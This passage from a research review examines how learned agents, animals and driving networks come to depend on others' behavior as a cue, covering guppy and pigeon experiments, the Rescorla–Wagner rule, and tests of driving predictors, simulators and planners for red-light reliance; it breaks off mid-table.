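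In a second task, agents had to visit goals in a hidden order on a grid of which they saw only a small part. This task also incidentally tested them without experts, since they were mostly or entirely alone in the last attempt or two. Their scores usually dropped slightly in those attempts, which Cook and colleagues interpret as a remaining overreliance on demonstrations. The drop was far smaller than the collapse that Borsa and colleagues describe, as expected, because these agents' training always ended with an attempt on their own. The best experts for training on this task were more accurate than those for the digit task but still imperfect, so the right amount of expert error depends on how hard it is for agents to learn to follow the experts.

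### Cloned agents

Unlike the cloned car, all these learners collected rewards. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) ran the nearest experiment on cloning in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*. They trained small language models to continue recorded routes across a 20-by-20 grid, where some squares were hazards with a penalty of 20 points each. An expert always took the best route around the hazards, while a novice ignored them. In some recordings, the expert took over after the novice had spent two moves in a row inside a hazard.

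Models trained only on the corrected novices learned to reach the goal but not to avoid the hazards. In their training routes, an agent often enters a hazard and is then corrected. Models trained only on the expert mostly avoided hazards, but if they started inside one they couldn't produce a valid route out, because the expert had never entered a hazard.

The researchers then labeled each stretch of the recordings by whether a novice or an expert was in control. Even when only 500 of the 100,000 recordings showed an expert acting alone, a model given the "expert" label at the start of a test found the best route in about 30% of the cases where the novice would have crossed a hazard. Models trained on the same mixture without labels almost never did. But the models trained with labels failed completely when the researchers left out the label in the test.

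The models had therefore come to depend on labels that identified whose behavior to expect. Every training route had carried a label, so the data didn't determine what a model should do without one. When Yu and colleagues hid the labels in part of the training data, the models no longer failed completely without them. They did as well as the share of expert routes in the data allowed, and they could still use a label when there was one. The remedy resembles expert dropout, but the result is only indirectly relevant to the cloned car, because a neighbor's braking is a reaction to the hazard, whereas a label is a fixed mark in the data. There was also no other agent on the grid during the tests.

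Ndousse and colleagues cloned their experts from recordings and compared the clones with novices trained by reinforcement learning. In the three new environments they tried, the clones did worse than the experts they had copied. But all the scores reported for the clones come from grids with experts present. A closer test would have also run the clones alone, and we can't tell from these scores how they would have done.

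No published study appears to have cloned an agent from recordings made around other agents, then compared the clone's performance with and without other agents present, in a task where it could perceive the hazard itself. Such a study would directly test the cloned car's problem. The reinforcement learning experiments can't replace it, because dependence may arise under different conditions. Novices in Goal Cycle came to rely on experts only when mistakes carried a large penalty, whereas cloning penalizes only wrong predictions of the expert's action.

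## Animal experiments: what followers know when alone

In *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy*, Brown and Laland (2002) used a moving trawl net as an artificial predator to find out what guppies learn when they escape behind others. A guppy could see both the approaching net and which way other guppies swam. The researchers trained some females to escape by one of two routes, then put untrained females in with them. In a control group, the companions were also untrained.

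With trained companions, the untrained fish overwhelmingly took the companions' route and escaped faster than the control fish. After Brown and Laland removed the companions, the fish still escaped faster than the controls, but they were equally likely to use either route. They had learned to escape the net without help and had lost only a preference between two routes that both led to safety.

Brown and Laland call this loss social release. They hypothesize that an animal conforms while its companions are present and becomes free to try something else once they leave.

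### Wild guppies and zebrafish

Reader, Kendal and Laland (2003), in *Social learning of foraging sites and escape routes in wild Trinidadian guppies*, ran a similar experiment in three rivers. They dragged a net through a mesh box toward a barrier with two holes, one bordered in red and the other in yellow. They had trained some fish to use one hole while the other was closed. Fourteen groups of four untrained fish then had five two-minute bouts with trained companions and three without.

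These wild fish kept some of the preference, though removing the companions weakened it. Groups that had followed red-trained fish still favored the red hole more than groups that had followed yellow-trained fish, judging by how soon they swam through each hole. The number of fish using each hole differed in the same direction, but not significantly (p = 0.07). Reader and colleagues suggest that wild guppies keep using a known route because trying a new one may be risky when a predator is near, whereas domesticated guppies have faced less selection of this kind.

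Cognition and Culture's *What explains the stability of animal culture?* describes how Charlotte Lindeyer and Simon Reader repeated the test with zebrafish. Four untrained fish spent four trials with two, four or six trained ones, then four trials without them. The untrained fish learned to escape faster and to prefer the route they had been following, and both effects lasted after the trained fish were gone. The researchers then used these fish as companions for a new group, and so on for three generations. Escape times stayed the same across generations, but the route preference gradually disappeared.

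Both experiments tested the fish without their trained companions, but still in groups of four. One or two fish that remembered the route could have led the rest, so the results show what the group could do but not what each fish would do alone. Reader and colleagues analyzed group averages because fish that took the same route may not have chosen it independently.

### Followers that learn less

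Unlike the trawl experiments, *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (1998) included a wrong route. Laland and Williams trained small groups of guppies to reach a feeder by either a short route or a long one that took more energy. They then replaced the trained fish one by one with untrained fish. Three days after the last trained fish had left, the groups' choice of route still depended strongly on what the original members had learned. Untrained fish that had swum with long-route companions were also slower to learn the short route than fish that foraged alone.

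An experiment with homing pigeons compared learning in company with learning alone even more directly. The birds had to find the one cup with food among nine lidded cups in an indoor arena. Ten untrained pigeons had their first session either alone or with a trained bird, and then all of them searched alone. Those that had started with a trained bird walked further and opened more wrong cups than the others. The sample was small and the task involved no danger, but this comparison is the right way to test whether learning in company makes animals perform worse when alone.

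Pigeons can also fail to learn a skill because they eat what others find. Giraldeau and Lefebvre reported in 1987 that a naive pigeon could learn a food-finding technique by watching a trained bird, but usually failed to learn it if it also ate some of the food that the trained bird uncovered. Scroungers can sometimes find food themselves, though. *Scrounger numbers and the inhibition of social learning in pigeons* cites both the 1987 result and an earlier study by the same researchers, which found that the roles of producer and scrounger were exchangeable in a captive flock.

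Less skilled companions can be easier to learn from. Swaney, Kendal and colleagues (2001) put untrained guppies with companions that had been trained either well or poorly on a maze route to a feeder. Fish with well-trained companions did better at first, but fish with poorly trained companions learned the route faster. The well-trained guppies swam too quickly for the others to follow, though they could draw attention to the hole that led to the food. The poorly trained guppies swam more slowly and led others along the whole route.

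In *Interactions between shoal size and conformity in guppy social foraging* (Day, MacDonald and colleagues, 2001), guppies had to swim through a partition to reach food. Being in a larger group helped them learn to do this when they could still see their companions through the partition, but made learning harder when they couldn't. A fish may therefore stay put because it doesn't want to be the first to leave its group, even if it could find the food.

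### Overshadowing and blocking

When two cues predict the same outcome, the presence of one can reduce what an animal learns about the other. In overshadowing, an animal that meets a strong cue and a weak cue together learns less about the weak one than if it had met that cue alone. In blocking, an animal that already knows one cue predicts an outcome learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it. Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking in the late 1960s. He first taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock. When he then added a light to the noise, the rats learned almost nothing about the light.

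Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained both effects in 1972 with a rule for how much an animal learns about each cue on each trial:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is how strongly the animal associates cue i with the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is the change in that strength on one trial. αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The term in brackets is the animal's surprise. Once the cues together fully predict the outcome, the surprise is zero and the animal stops learning about any of them.

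Suppose an animal meets a predator that always attacks, and its companions always flee first. Let the companions' flight be four times as noticeable as the predator (α = 0.4 for the flight and 0.1 for the predator), with β = 1. The rule then gives these strengths.

| Encounters | Predator, if met alone | Predator, if met in company | Companions' flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
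| 5 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The animal in company learns about the predator for a few encounters, and then the predator's strength stops at 0.20. If the animal later meets the predator alone, its response is less than a quarter as strong as it would have been after twenty solitary encounters. If it had learned to trust its companions completely before first meeting the predator, their strength would start at 1 and the predator's would stay at zero, an effect called blocking.

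In the worked traffic example, the policy followed the neighbors because they were right more often than the car's software. Here, both cues are always right, but the animal still learns too little about the predator because its companions are more noticeable. A network with a single linear layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error, adjusts its weights by the same rule, so it could develop the same fault from perfect data. If the companions sometimes fled for no reason or failed to flee, the predator would be the more reliable cue, and with enough encounters its strength as a cue would rise toward 1.

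### Cue competition or lack of practice

A simpler explanation for a follower's poor performance is that it has had less practice, because it let others find the food or choose the route. If so, how much an animal learns should depend on how often it has done the task, not on who was with it. Overshadowing instead predicts that an animal with a skilled companion will learn less than one without, even if both have done the task equally often.

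Lack of practice alone doesn't easily explain the results from Giraldeau and Lefebvre's pigeons. The birds that only watched had no practice either, yet they could learn the technique. Eating the trained bird's food was what interfered. The pigeons that ate it may have learned to associate the food with the trained bird and so learned less about the technique. But a pigeon that has just eaten may also be less motivated to try for itself, and a bird picking up seed isn't watching how its companion found it.

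Overshadowing could also explain why Brown and Laland's guppies lost their preference for a route. They had swum it repeatedly, but they could have done so by watching the fish ahead and learned little about the route itself. If so, overshadowing was only partial in wild guppies and zebrafish, which kept some of their preference. Another explanation is that a fish with two equally good exits has no reason to stick to one.

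Practice seems the better explanation for the maze experiment of Swaney and colleagues. Fish learned faster behind companions they could follow along the route, and following presumably led them to swim more of it themselves. In the long-route experiment, fish that stayed with their companions probably tried the short route less often than fish foraging alone, which would be enough to slow their learning of it. The homing pigeon result fits both explanations, because a bird that follows a trained companion searches less and also has a more noticeable cue than the cup's position.

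A decisive experiment would have animals do a task equally often with and without a skilled companion, then test each one alone. None of the experiments above matched practice this way, so overshadowing may plausibly have contributed to the animal results, but this is not established. The same uncertainty applies to the novice in Goal Cycle, whose solo score fell during long training beside experts.

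### Learning what other animals' behavior means

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a companion like any other cue, whose meaning the animal has to learn. Bumblebees provide some of the best evidence for this. *Social Information Transmission in Animals* reports that they tend to choose flowers of the same color as those they have seen other bees choose. In 2013, Erika Dawson and colleagues showed that this depends on the bees' past experience. Bees that had previously found sugar where other bees were feeding copied the color choices of others, while bees that had found a bitter liquid beside other bees avoided the colors that others chose.

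The observers in that experiment watched from behind a screen and then chose a flower by themselves. They could do so because they combined two learned associations, one between other bees and sugar and one between the flower's color and other bees. Even a tendency to follow others can therefore come from ordinary learning about rewards, and experience can reverse it. The clone in the traffic example learns its response to the neighbors' braking in a similar way.

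### Relying on one's own information

Animals with good information of their own often use it, but companions can still influence them. *Teaching laboratory for large cohorts of undergraduates* (Borcherding, Webster and Heubel, 2019) reports roughly 780 trials that students ran with three-spined sticklebacks over nine years. Some fish had learned to feed at a green tube, while others had never seen a feeding tube. Each fish received social information from companions feeding at a green or a gray tube, and only that tube had food.

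The trained fish were less likely to go to the right place first when the food was at the gray tube than when it was at the green one, but they made more feeding attempts than untrained fish in both cases. Their training had taught them a wrong location but also a useful skill, which untrained fish did not gain by watching others. Personal experience does not always outweigh what fish see others do. In another experiment that Borcherding and colleagues describe, sticklebacks that had learned to feed on sand spent more time searching gravel after seeing others feed there.

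The 2026 guppy study by Vila-Pouca and colleagues tested how fish recover when a demonstrator is wrong. Some of its 50 females came from lines that the researchers had bred from survivors of real predation for three generations. The rest came from control lines, which had seen and smelled predators but had never been hunted. Before each trial, a fish watched a video of another guppy taking food from under a blue or a black disc. It then chose between the discs alone. For some fish, the guppy in the video always chose the disc that the watching fish couldn't move.

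Among fish that learned the task, control fish with a misleading demonstrator needed 1.8 times as many trials as control fish with a correct one. In the predation lines, whether the demonstrator was correct or misleading made no significant difference. All 11 control fish that received misleading information eventually chose correctly seven times in a row, whereas the trained agent that followed an "anti-expert" never recovered in this way.

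The groups were small, and the fish were in no danger during the test. Vila-Pouca and colleagues think the predation lines may pay less attention to demonstrators or correct themselves faster. They also cite experiments in which fish used social information more when the stakes were higher. Minnows, for example, followed others more when a model predator was present, even though they had reliable information of their own.

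Birds in the wild also differ in how much they react to others' alarms. In *Foraging ecology drives social information reliance in an avian eavesdropping community*, Jones and Sieving (2019) played the alarm call of a tufted titmouse to 242 birds of 31 species in Florida forests with no predator present. The birds dived for cover or froze in 87% of cases. The eastern phoebe, a flycatcher that sits and scans the open air for insects, accounted for nearly half of the failures to respond. Jones and Sieving conclude that flycatchers can rely more on their own eyes because they have a better view than birds that search among leaves.

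A bird that can recognize a hawk on its own may still hide from a false alarm, since an unseen hawk could well be nearby. To find out whether the bird depends on the caller, the researchers would have had to show it a hawk without the call.

### Animals that learned from others and managed alone

Animals can learn from others to recognize a hazard and then recognize it when alone. For *Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks* (2020), Hämäläinen, Mappes and colleagues caught 39 great tits and 48 blue tits in Finland. Some birds watched a video of a tit tasting bitter food and reacting with disgust, while the others saw only the food. The researchers then gave the birds eight pieces of good almond in packets marked with a cross and eight bitter pieces in packets marked with a square.

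Birds of both species ate fewer of the bitter pieces if they had watched a video of another bird's bad experience. The effect was stronger in blue tits, even though ten other blue tits had preferred squares in an earlier test, so the video worked against an existing preference. The birds could also learn by tasting the food during the trial, but those that had seen the video made fewer mistakes while learning and did not need a demonstrator present when they chose.

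According to *Social Information Transmission in Animals*, rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory learned to fear snakes from videos of wild-reared monkeys reacting to them. They didn't learn to fear a flower from the same kind of video, so what an animal learns to fear depends on what it is ready to learn as well as on what it sees. Vila-Pouca and colleagues also mention fathead minnows that learned to respond to the smell of an unfamiliar predator after smelling it while watching other fish take fright.

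Animals can also retain knowledge about food after learning it in company:

- In *Who follows whom?* (1998), guppies learned to prefer a route or food site after following a shoal there only three times.
- In *Information-Transfer in Pigeon Colonies* (1986), naive pigeons learned the location of a good feeding area by following experienced birds from their loft.
- The researchers behind *Social learning in birds and its role in shaping a foraging niche* swapped eggs between the nests of blue tits and great tits. The young birds shifted toward the feeding sites of their foster parents' species, and the effect lasted for life.

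These cases differ from the failures partly in the role of the other animal. When a monkey sees a snake and then another monkey's fear, the fear serves as the outcome, in place of a bite. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, it contributes to λ, so the observer learns about the snake. When a companion instead finds the food or leads the way out, its behavior is a cue that competes with other cues to predict the same outcome. Similarly, in the traffic example, a network can ignore the light if it receives the neighbors' braking as an input, but it must learn to detect the light if it has to predict their braking from the image of the light alone.

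Another difference is whether the animal then acts for itself. The foster-raised tits fed themselves every day after leaving the nest, and the tits in the video experiment could tell by tasting the food whether they had chosen well. But the scrounging pigeons got the food without using the technique, and the long-route guppies reached the feeder without having to try anything else. The wild guppies that followed others through a hole had at least swum through it themselves, which may be why they kept part of what they had learned.

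These differences come from comparing separate experiments on different species and tasks, so neither is a proven cause. Studies of hazards also often lack a comparison group that learned about the same danger alone. Without one, we can tell that a follower knows something about the danger, but not how much it failed to learn because others were there. The review *Social learning about predators* notes that most known examples of learning to avoid predators involve social information, while the effects of direct experience have received little attention.

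## Driving studies: policies and predictors that react to surrounding traffic

Unlike biologists studying animals, researchers studying driving networks know which recordings a network learned from and can delete the other cars from a scene without changing the traffic light. Ordinary driving data can teach a network to use other cars' braking as a cue, because the neighboring cars and the recorded driver brake for the same red lights within a few seconds of each other.

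The networks in these studies include predictors, which forecast where road users will go, simulators, which move all the road users in a virtual scene, and planners, which choose a path for one car. Many of them learn by matching recorded behavior, as behavioral cloning does, so they can pick up the same misleading cues. But a predictor doesn't control a car, so its errors are only indirect evidence of what a policy would do.

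### Deleting road users that don't matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested predictors by deleting road users that had no influence on the car whose path the predictor was forecasting, which was always the car that recorded the scene. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where the task is to predict the next eight seconds of a scene from about one second of it.

Five people watched each 20-second segment and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced this car at any point. A road user counted as causal if any of the five marked it. The labelers were told to include doubtful cases, because deleting a road user that did matter could change the correct answer. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as causal. The labelers often disagreed, and 24% of the causal road users were marked by only one person.

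Each network proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six:

error = min over k of (1/T) Σₜ | ŷₜ(k) − yₜ |

Here yₜ is the car's recorded position at time t, ŷₜ(k) is its position on proposed path k, and T is the number of time steps. The researchers deleted road users in four ways and measured the absolute change in each scene's error.

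| Deleted road users | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal ones | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal ones | 0.131 m |
| As many non-causal ones as there were causal ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

Deleting the causal road users changed the error nearly three times as much as deleting an equal number of non-causal ones, as it should. But deleting all the non-causal road users, who are far more numerous, had almost as large an effect. Across six networks, deleting them changed the error by an average of 25% to 38% of its original value.

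Overall averages don't show most of this. The average error of one network, MultiPath++, rose only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 meters, because decreases in some scenes largely canceled out increases in others. The average size of the change per scene, in either direction, was 0.141 meters. In most scenes the error changed little, but in some it changed by more than a meter, and occasionally by as much as eight.

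Sensitivity to irrelevant road users is a different fault from dependence on them. A predictor that changes its forecast when a distant parked car disappears is using a cue it should ignore, but it may still respond correctly to a traffic light whether or not the car is there.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks were using other cars, instead of the map, to work out where they could drive. Of the explanations they offer, this one is closer to dependence on other agents. The networks received a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights, yet they predicted paths that broke the rules of the road after some deletions of other agents. If this explanation is right, the networks failed without the social cue even though they had direct evidence. But it rests on individual examples, and the networks may instead have failed because nearly empty scenes were rare in the training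 data.

Deleting the road users that influenced a driver often changes what the car should do, so it is not a reliable test of how a policy behaves alone. If a driver stopped for a pedestrian and researchers delete the pedestrian, a network that predicts the car will drive on is correct, but its measured error rises because the recorded car stopped. A red light is an exception, since the car should stop whoever else is there.

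When a car is at the front of its lane, labelers would probably not mark the cars waiting in the next lane as causal. Deleting the non-causal road users would then remove the neighbors that the cloned car takes its cues from, without changing the right answer. Breaking down the results by the color of the light could therefore test whether a model depends on those neighbors. The scenes would have to start before the car began to brake, because a network given a second of braking as input can predict more braking without using the light or the neighbors.

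Cars further back in a queue are less useful for this purpose. Roelofs and colleagues expected labelers to mark only the car directly in front as causal when five were waiting ahead, even though braking by the first car would eventually affect the last. Deleting the non-causal cars leaves the car in front, and deleting the causal ones leaves the other four.

The researchers also tried deleting road users at random during training, each with a probability of 10%. Deleting only stationary ones made a version of MultiPath++ less sensitive (0.183 meters of change instead of 0.226) and more accurate on the original scenes. Deleting moving ones as well also made it less sensitive, but raised its error on the original scenes from 0.900 to 0.948 meters. If a deleted car was the reason the driver braked, the network is trained to brake without a cause. This happens less often when only stationary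 road users are deleted, because they are less likely to affect what the driver does.

### When the car ahead also moves

A planner may use a predictor to check a plan by asking what other drivers would do if the car carried it out. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, show how a correlation between two cars can make a dangerous plan look safe. Their predictor, built at Waymo, treats driving somewhat like language. It divides each path into half-second steps, chooses each step from 169 possible movements, and predicts the steps in order:

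p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Πₜ p(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

Aₜ stands for the movements of all modeled road users at step t, and S is the initial scene. Each road user's next movement can depend on what the others have already done, but not on what they will do later.

The researchers fixed one road user's future path and predicted another's. They varied how much of the fixed path the predictor could use and scored its accuracy with a standard measure on which higher is better.

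| What the predictor knows about the fixed path | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.395 |
| Each step after it has happened | 0.410 |
| The whole path in advance | 0.427 |

Knowing the whole path in advance gave the best score, but Seff and colleagues explain that much of this gain comes from predictions that make no sense as reactions. Their example is an autonomous car stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind usually moves forward because the car ahead has moved. Given that the rear car will move, a predictor therefore predicts that the front car will move too. A planner that treats this as a reaction would rate driving forward as safe and hit a stationary car.

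Suppose that the front car drives off in 30% of recorded scenes, and that the rear car never moves unless the front car has moved. Then:

P(front car moves | rear car moves) = 1

P(front car moves | do(rear car moves)) = 0.30

The first line describes the recordings, and the second describes what happens if the planner decides to go. Seeing the neighbors brake differs from making them brake in the same way. Here too, the wrong quantity scores better on recorded data.

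Revealing each step only after it has happened prevents this mistake, because the front car's predicted movement can't depend on what the rear car does later. Seff and colleagues don't claim that their model captures causes in general, since an unobserved factor may still influence both cars.

A traffic light can be such a hidden cause. The predictor receives the state of the lights only at the start of the eight seconds. In recorded data, if a car waiting at a red light pulls away three seconds later, the light has most likely turned green, so the predictor could forecast that the car in the next lane will go too. But if a planner made the first car go, the light might still be red. The planner would then be treating its own move as evidence that the way was clear, and the forecast for the next car would seem to confirm it.

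### Simulators that control every car

Engineers would like to train driving policies inside learned simulators, in which a network moves the surrounding traffic. Developers usually test these simulators by letting the network control every road user, including the car that the policy will later drive. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) instead tested simulators by making one car repeat its recorded path and letting the network control everyone else.

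In one scene, the real car stopped when the light turned yellow, but the network's version of it drove through the intersection without slowing. When the researchers replayed the real car's path, the simulated car behind it didn't react and ran into it.

To count such failures, they used a standard score for how realistic a simulation is. M is the score when the network controls everyone, and M̂ is the score when one car repeats its recorded path:

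ΔM = M − M̂

A scene counts as confused if the score drops by more than 0.05, which was then the gap between the leading simulator and TrafficBots V1.5, the main simulator studied. The researchers calculated the drop both with and without the replayed car, and exceeding the threshold in either case was enough. Including the replayed car can hide errors by the others because its motion is perfectly realistic, but leaving it out would hide collisions with it.

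| Simulator | Realism when it controls everyone | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |

These figures come from 4,393 scenes and cover the road users that the benchmark normally scores. When Schofield and colleagues also scored the road users that the labelers in *Causal Agents* had marked as relevant, the rate for TrafficBots rose from 16.7% to 24.8%. The usual test had therefore left out some of the relevant road users. A scene counts as confused if it shows any large loss of realism, whether or not it contains a crash.

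GUMP was more realistic than TrafficBots when it controlled every agent, but it was confused twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute the differences between the simulators to how they were trained. TrafficBots and GUMP learned by running whole scenes forward under their own control, so the network always determined what the other cars did. SMART learned to predict each next step from recorded traffic, where real drivers controlled the other cars.

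Control dropout is their remedy for simulators that learn by running whole scenes. During training, each road user has a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the network's choice. This cut the rate of confused scenes by more than half with little loss of realism. The method resembles expert dropout, in which Bhoopchand and colleagues made the expert disappear, except that here the other road user stays in view and stops cooperating.

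The simulated car that hit the stopping car reacted too little to its neighbor, while the cloned car in the example reacts too much to other cars. In both cases, the surrounding cars in training behaved in only one way. TrafficBots was trained only with cars whose behavior fitted its own plans, and the cloned car was trained only on red lights at which other cars were braking.

The fault could also affect policies trained in the simulator. Schofield and colleagues point out that a policy would be hit from behind when it stopped at an intersection, and so would learn not to stop. Such a policy might run red lights on an empty road because its training penalized stopping, even if it recognized the light and had never used other cars as a cue.

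### Editing a scene object by object

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses a driving planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. Each vehicle, pedestrian, traffic cone, stop sign and traffic light has its own entry with a position and size. The researchers could therefore move or delete one object at a time, whereas it is hard to remove one car from a camera image and leave everything else intact. The planner learned by imitating a rule-based expert in the driving simulator CARLA, from about 500,000 samples.

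It drives well by the standards of the field, scoring 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a set of short test routes, where the expert scored 97.0. On much longer routes it scored 28.6, less than half the expert's 61.6. The researchers edited scenes to find out why.

In several scenes, the expert had to wait for oncoming traffic to pass before steering around an obstacle. The expert started to turn only when the road was clear, so the training data never showed a turned car with traffic still coming. Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the planner's car by hand while traffic was still coming. In all four scenes they tested, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned about 10 to 15 degrees. The oncoming cars were still in the planner's input, but the planner used its car's rotation as the cue to go.

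The training data already included examples in which the researchers had slightly shifted and rotated the car. They report that this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The planner resembles the cloned driver in Vuorio and colleagues' icy-road example, which could treat its own high speed as evidence that there was no ice.

A second failure occurred in a scenario where a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The planner slowed down before the parked car had moved. It had learned to brake early because its training targets extend two seconds into the future, and a network can recognize this scenario from the distinctive way CARLA arranges the parked cars.

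Braking early made the planner less safe. CARLA times the parked car's start based on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delayed the hazard, and the planner came closer to the parked car than it ever had in training. When the researchers placed the planner less than 6 meters from the parked car, it planned to drive at 36 km/h and would have hit the car as it pulled out. The planner had learned when the expert usually brakes in this layout, but it had not learned to wait for the parked car.

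The planner also used the speed limit as a weaker substitute for the car's actual speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues had left the actual speed out of the input because including it made the planner worse through causal confusion, as in the inertia problem. When a pedestrian was crossing, the planner planned to stop closer to the pedestrian if the speed limit was higher, presumably because faster cars need more distance to stop.

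At construction sites, the planner responded to the cones behind the warning sign and ignored the sign. When the researchers removed the cones, it drove toward the sign. When they moved the whole site into the opposite lane or to the side of the road, it still swerved as if the site were in its path. The training data contained so few kinds of obstacles that the network did not need to learn where they were.

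Another problem was a deadlock between the car and pedestrians. Pedestrians in CARLA start to cross when the car comes close enough, but if the planner could see a pedestrian standing at the roadside, it stopped before it was that close and waited for the pedestrian to cross. The researchers solved this by including pedestrians in the input only while they were moving. The planner therefore has no direct evidence of a pedestrian who is about to step out, and can't react until the pedestrian has moved.

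None of these edits tests whether the planner relies on other vehicles at a red light. In most of them, the misleading cue came from the car itself or from fixed objects. But the planner receives the light and the other vehicles as separate objects, so researchers could use the same method to delete the vehicles and leave the light red. The results would apply most directly to CARLA, since Gerstenecker and colleagues note that some of the failures may be specific to its scenarios or to the expert. They also wouldn't show how often a camera-based policy would misread the light, because this planner receives a perfect list of objects.

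### Red lights on empty roads

In 2019, the cloned policies of Codevilla and colleagues crossed 27% to 47% of the lights on red in an empty town. To tell whether such a policy depends on other cars, we also need its results in traffic. If a policy that crosses 27% of lights on red when alone does the same in traffic, it is simply bad at stopping for lights. If it crosses only 3% in traffic, the other cars are helping it stop.

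Even then, the other cars may help only by blocking the way. Suppose a policy runs 27% of the red lights at which its car is first in its lane, whatever the other cars do. On an empty road, its car is always first. In dense traffic, it might be first at only one red light in three and blocked by the car ahead at the rest. The policy would then run only 9% of all red lights, even though it never used another car as a cue about the light. A fair test would compare the empty road only with red lights in traffic where the policy's car is first in its lane and other cars are waiting in the lanes beside it.

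Standard benchmarks don't make this comparison. The CARLA Leaderboard, which many driving policies have used, multiplies the percentage of the route that a car completes by a penalty for each mistake:

score = R × Πᵢ pᵢ^nᵢ

R is the percentage of the route completed, nᵢ is the number of mistakes of type i, and pᵢ is the penalty factor for that type, which is 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light scores 70, whether it was alone or passed a row of waiting cars. In the first version of the benchmark, 100 to 200 other vehicles drive around each map, so a policy that depends on other cars would often have some to follow.

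In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which four learned autopilots, which drive from raw sensor data, approach a crossing in CARLA. The only other vehicle is stationary, somewhere beyond the crossing. The light turns from green to yellow as the test begins and red three seconds later, and the cross street's light turns green two seconds after that. An autopilot fails if it enters on red or is still in the crossing when the cross street's light turns green.

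The car in this test must react first, because no neighboring car brakes to show that the light has changed. The researchers generate only situations in which a safe choice exists, so any failure is due to the autopilot. They run each situation five times because the autopilot can behave differently each time.

The stationary vehicle could still act as a cue. Li and colleagues vary its distance from the crossing between 0 and 520 meters. A policy that brakes for stopped cars might stop at the light when the vehicle is just beyond the crossing but drive through when the vehicle is far away. Comparing these cases would show whether the policy stopped because of the vehicle or the light.

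Across all the tests, which also covered merging, lane changes and yield signs, the researchers found safety problems in all four autopilots, including accidents and traffic violations. The autopilots' top speeds were only 4.0 to 6.5 meters per second (about 14 to 23 km/h), so the tests could have missed faults that would appear at normal speeds.

### A planner without traffic lights

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the carmaker Xiaomi. Its camera-based planner learns from a teacher policy trained by reinforcement learning in scenes from the nuPlan dataset. The teacher receives the positions of other road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights. The teacher wasn't cloned from human drivers, so its behavior is only indirect evidence about the cloned car.

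In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the teacher with and without the state of the traffic lights. Without it, the teacher scored only 0.3 to 1.9 points lower (out of 100) on six versions of the nuPlan test. Other cars may have provided some of the missing information. In three of the six versions, they repeat their recorded paths, so a policy could use them as a cue because they stop at red lights as the real drivers did.

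However, the small difference isn't good evidence that the teacher did so, because the nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations. A policy could run many red lights and lose few points. The researchers gave violation rates only for the versions that could see the lights, not for the one that couldn't. Failing at an empty intersection wouldn't make that version dependent by the definition used here, because it has no direct evidence of the light.

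The versions with traffic-light input are more informative. *DriveZero* counted red-light violations in scenes where the recorded human driver obeyed the light.

| Training of the teacher | Violation rate | Change in nuPlan scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the lights | 3.88% | – |
| Sees the lights and is rewarded for obeying them | 2.03% | −1.2 to −3.1 points |

The added reward nearly halved red-light violations but lowered the nuPlan score in all six versions of the test, so choosing between the two policies by score would favor the one that runs more red lights.

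The teacher that *DriveZero* uses for its main results gets no reward for obeying traffic lights. It loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, and faults such as speeding or nearly colliding, and it gets a bonus for reaching its goal. A red light therefore affects its reward mainly because cars may be crossing. At an empty intersection, stopping would only delay the bonus.

Such a policy could recognize a red light perfectly and still run it on an empty road because it has learned that red matters only when other cars are around. It would behave like the cloned car, and a comparison between busy and empty roads would wrongly classify it as dependent on traffic to detect the light. The cloned car needs to learn what a red light looks like without traffic, but this policy needs an incentive to stop for one. The violation rates don't separate empty intersections from busy ones, so they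 can't show whether the teacher behaves this way.

The camera-based planner learns to reproduce the teacher's paths, so it could inherit such a habit. On NAVSIMv2, which does score traffic-light compliance, it scored 99.8% in the first stage and 98.6% in the second, which moves the car away from its recorded position. These averages also combine empty and busy roads. If only 1% of the test scenes had the car alone at a red light, a policy that ran all of those lights but stopped correctly in traffic could score almost as well.

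## Tests for dependence and ways to reduce it

A test for dependence has to report each kind of scene separately, because an average over busy and empty roads can hide the fact that a policy runs every red light when it is alone. The light can be red or green, and the neighboring cars can brake, drive on or be absent, which makes six scenes. The table shows how often three policies from the worked example would stop in each scene. One follows its neighbors. Another uses only the vision software's report, which is right 90% of the time. The last has the "nobody present" input, so it follows its neighbors in traffic and uses the report when alone.

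| Scene | Follows neighbors | Uses only the report | Uses the report when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, neighbors brake | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Red light, neighbors drive on | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Red light, nobody present | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Green light, neighbors brake | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Green light, neighbors drive on | 0% | 10% | 0% |
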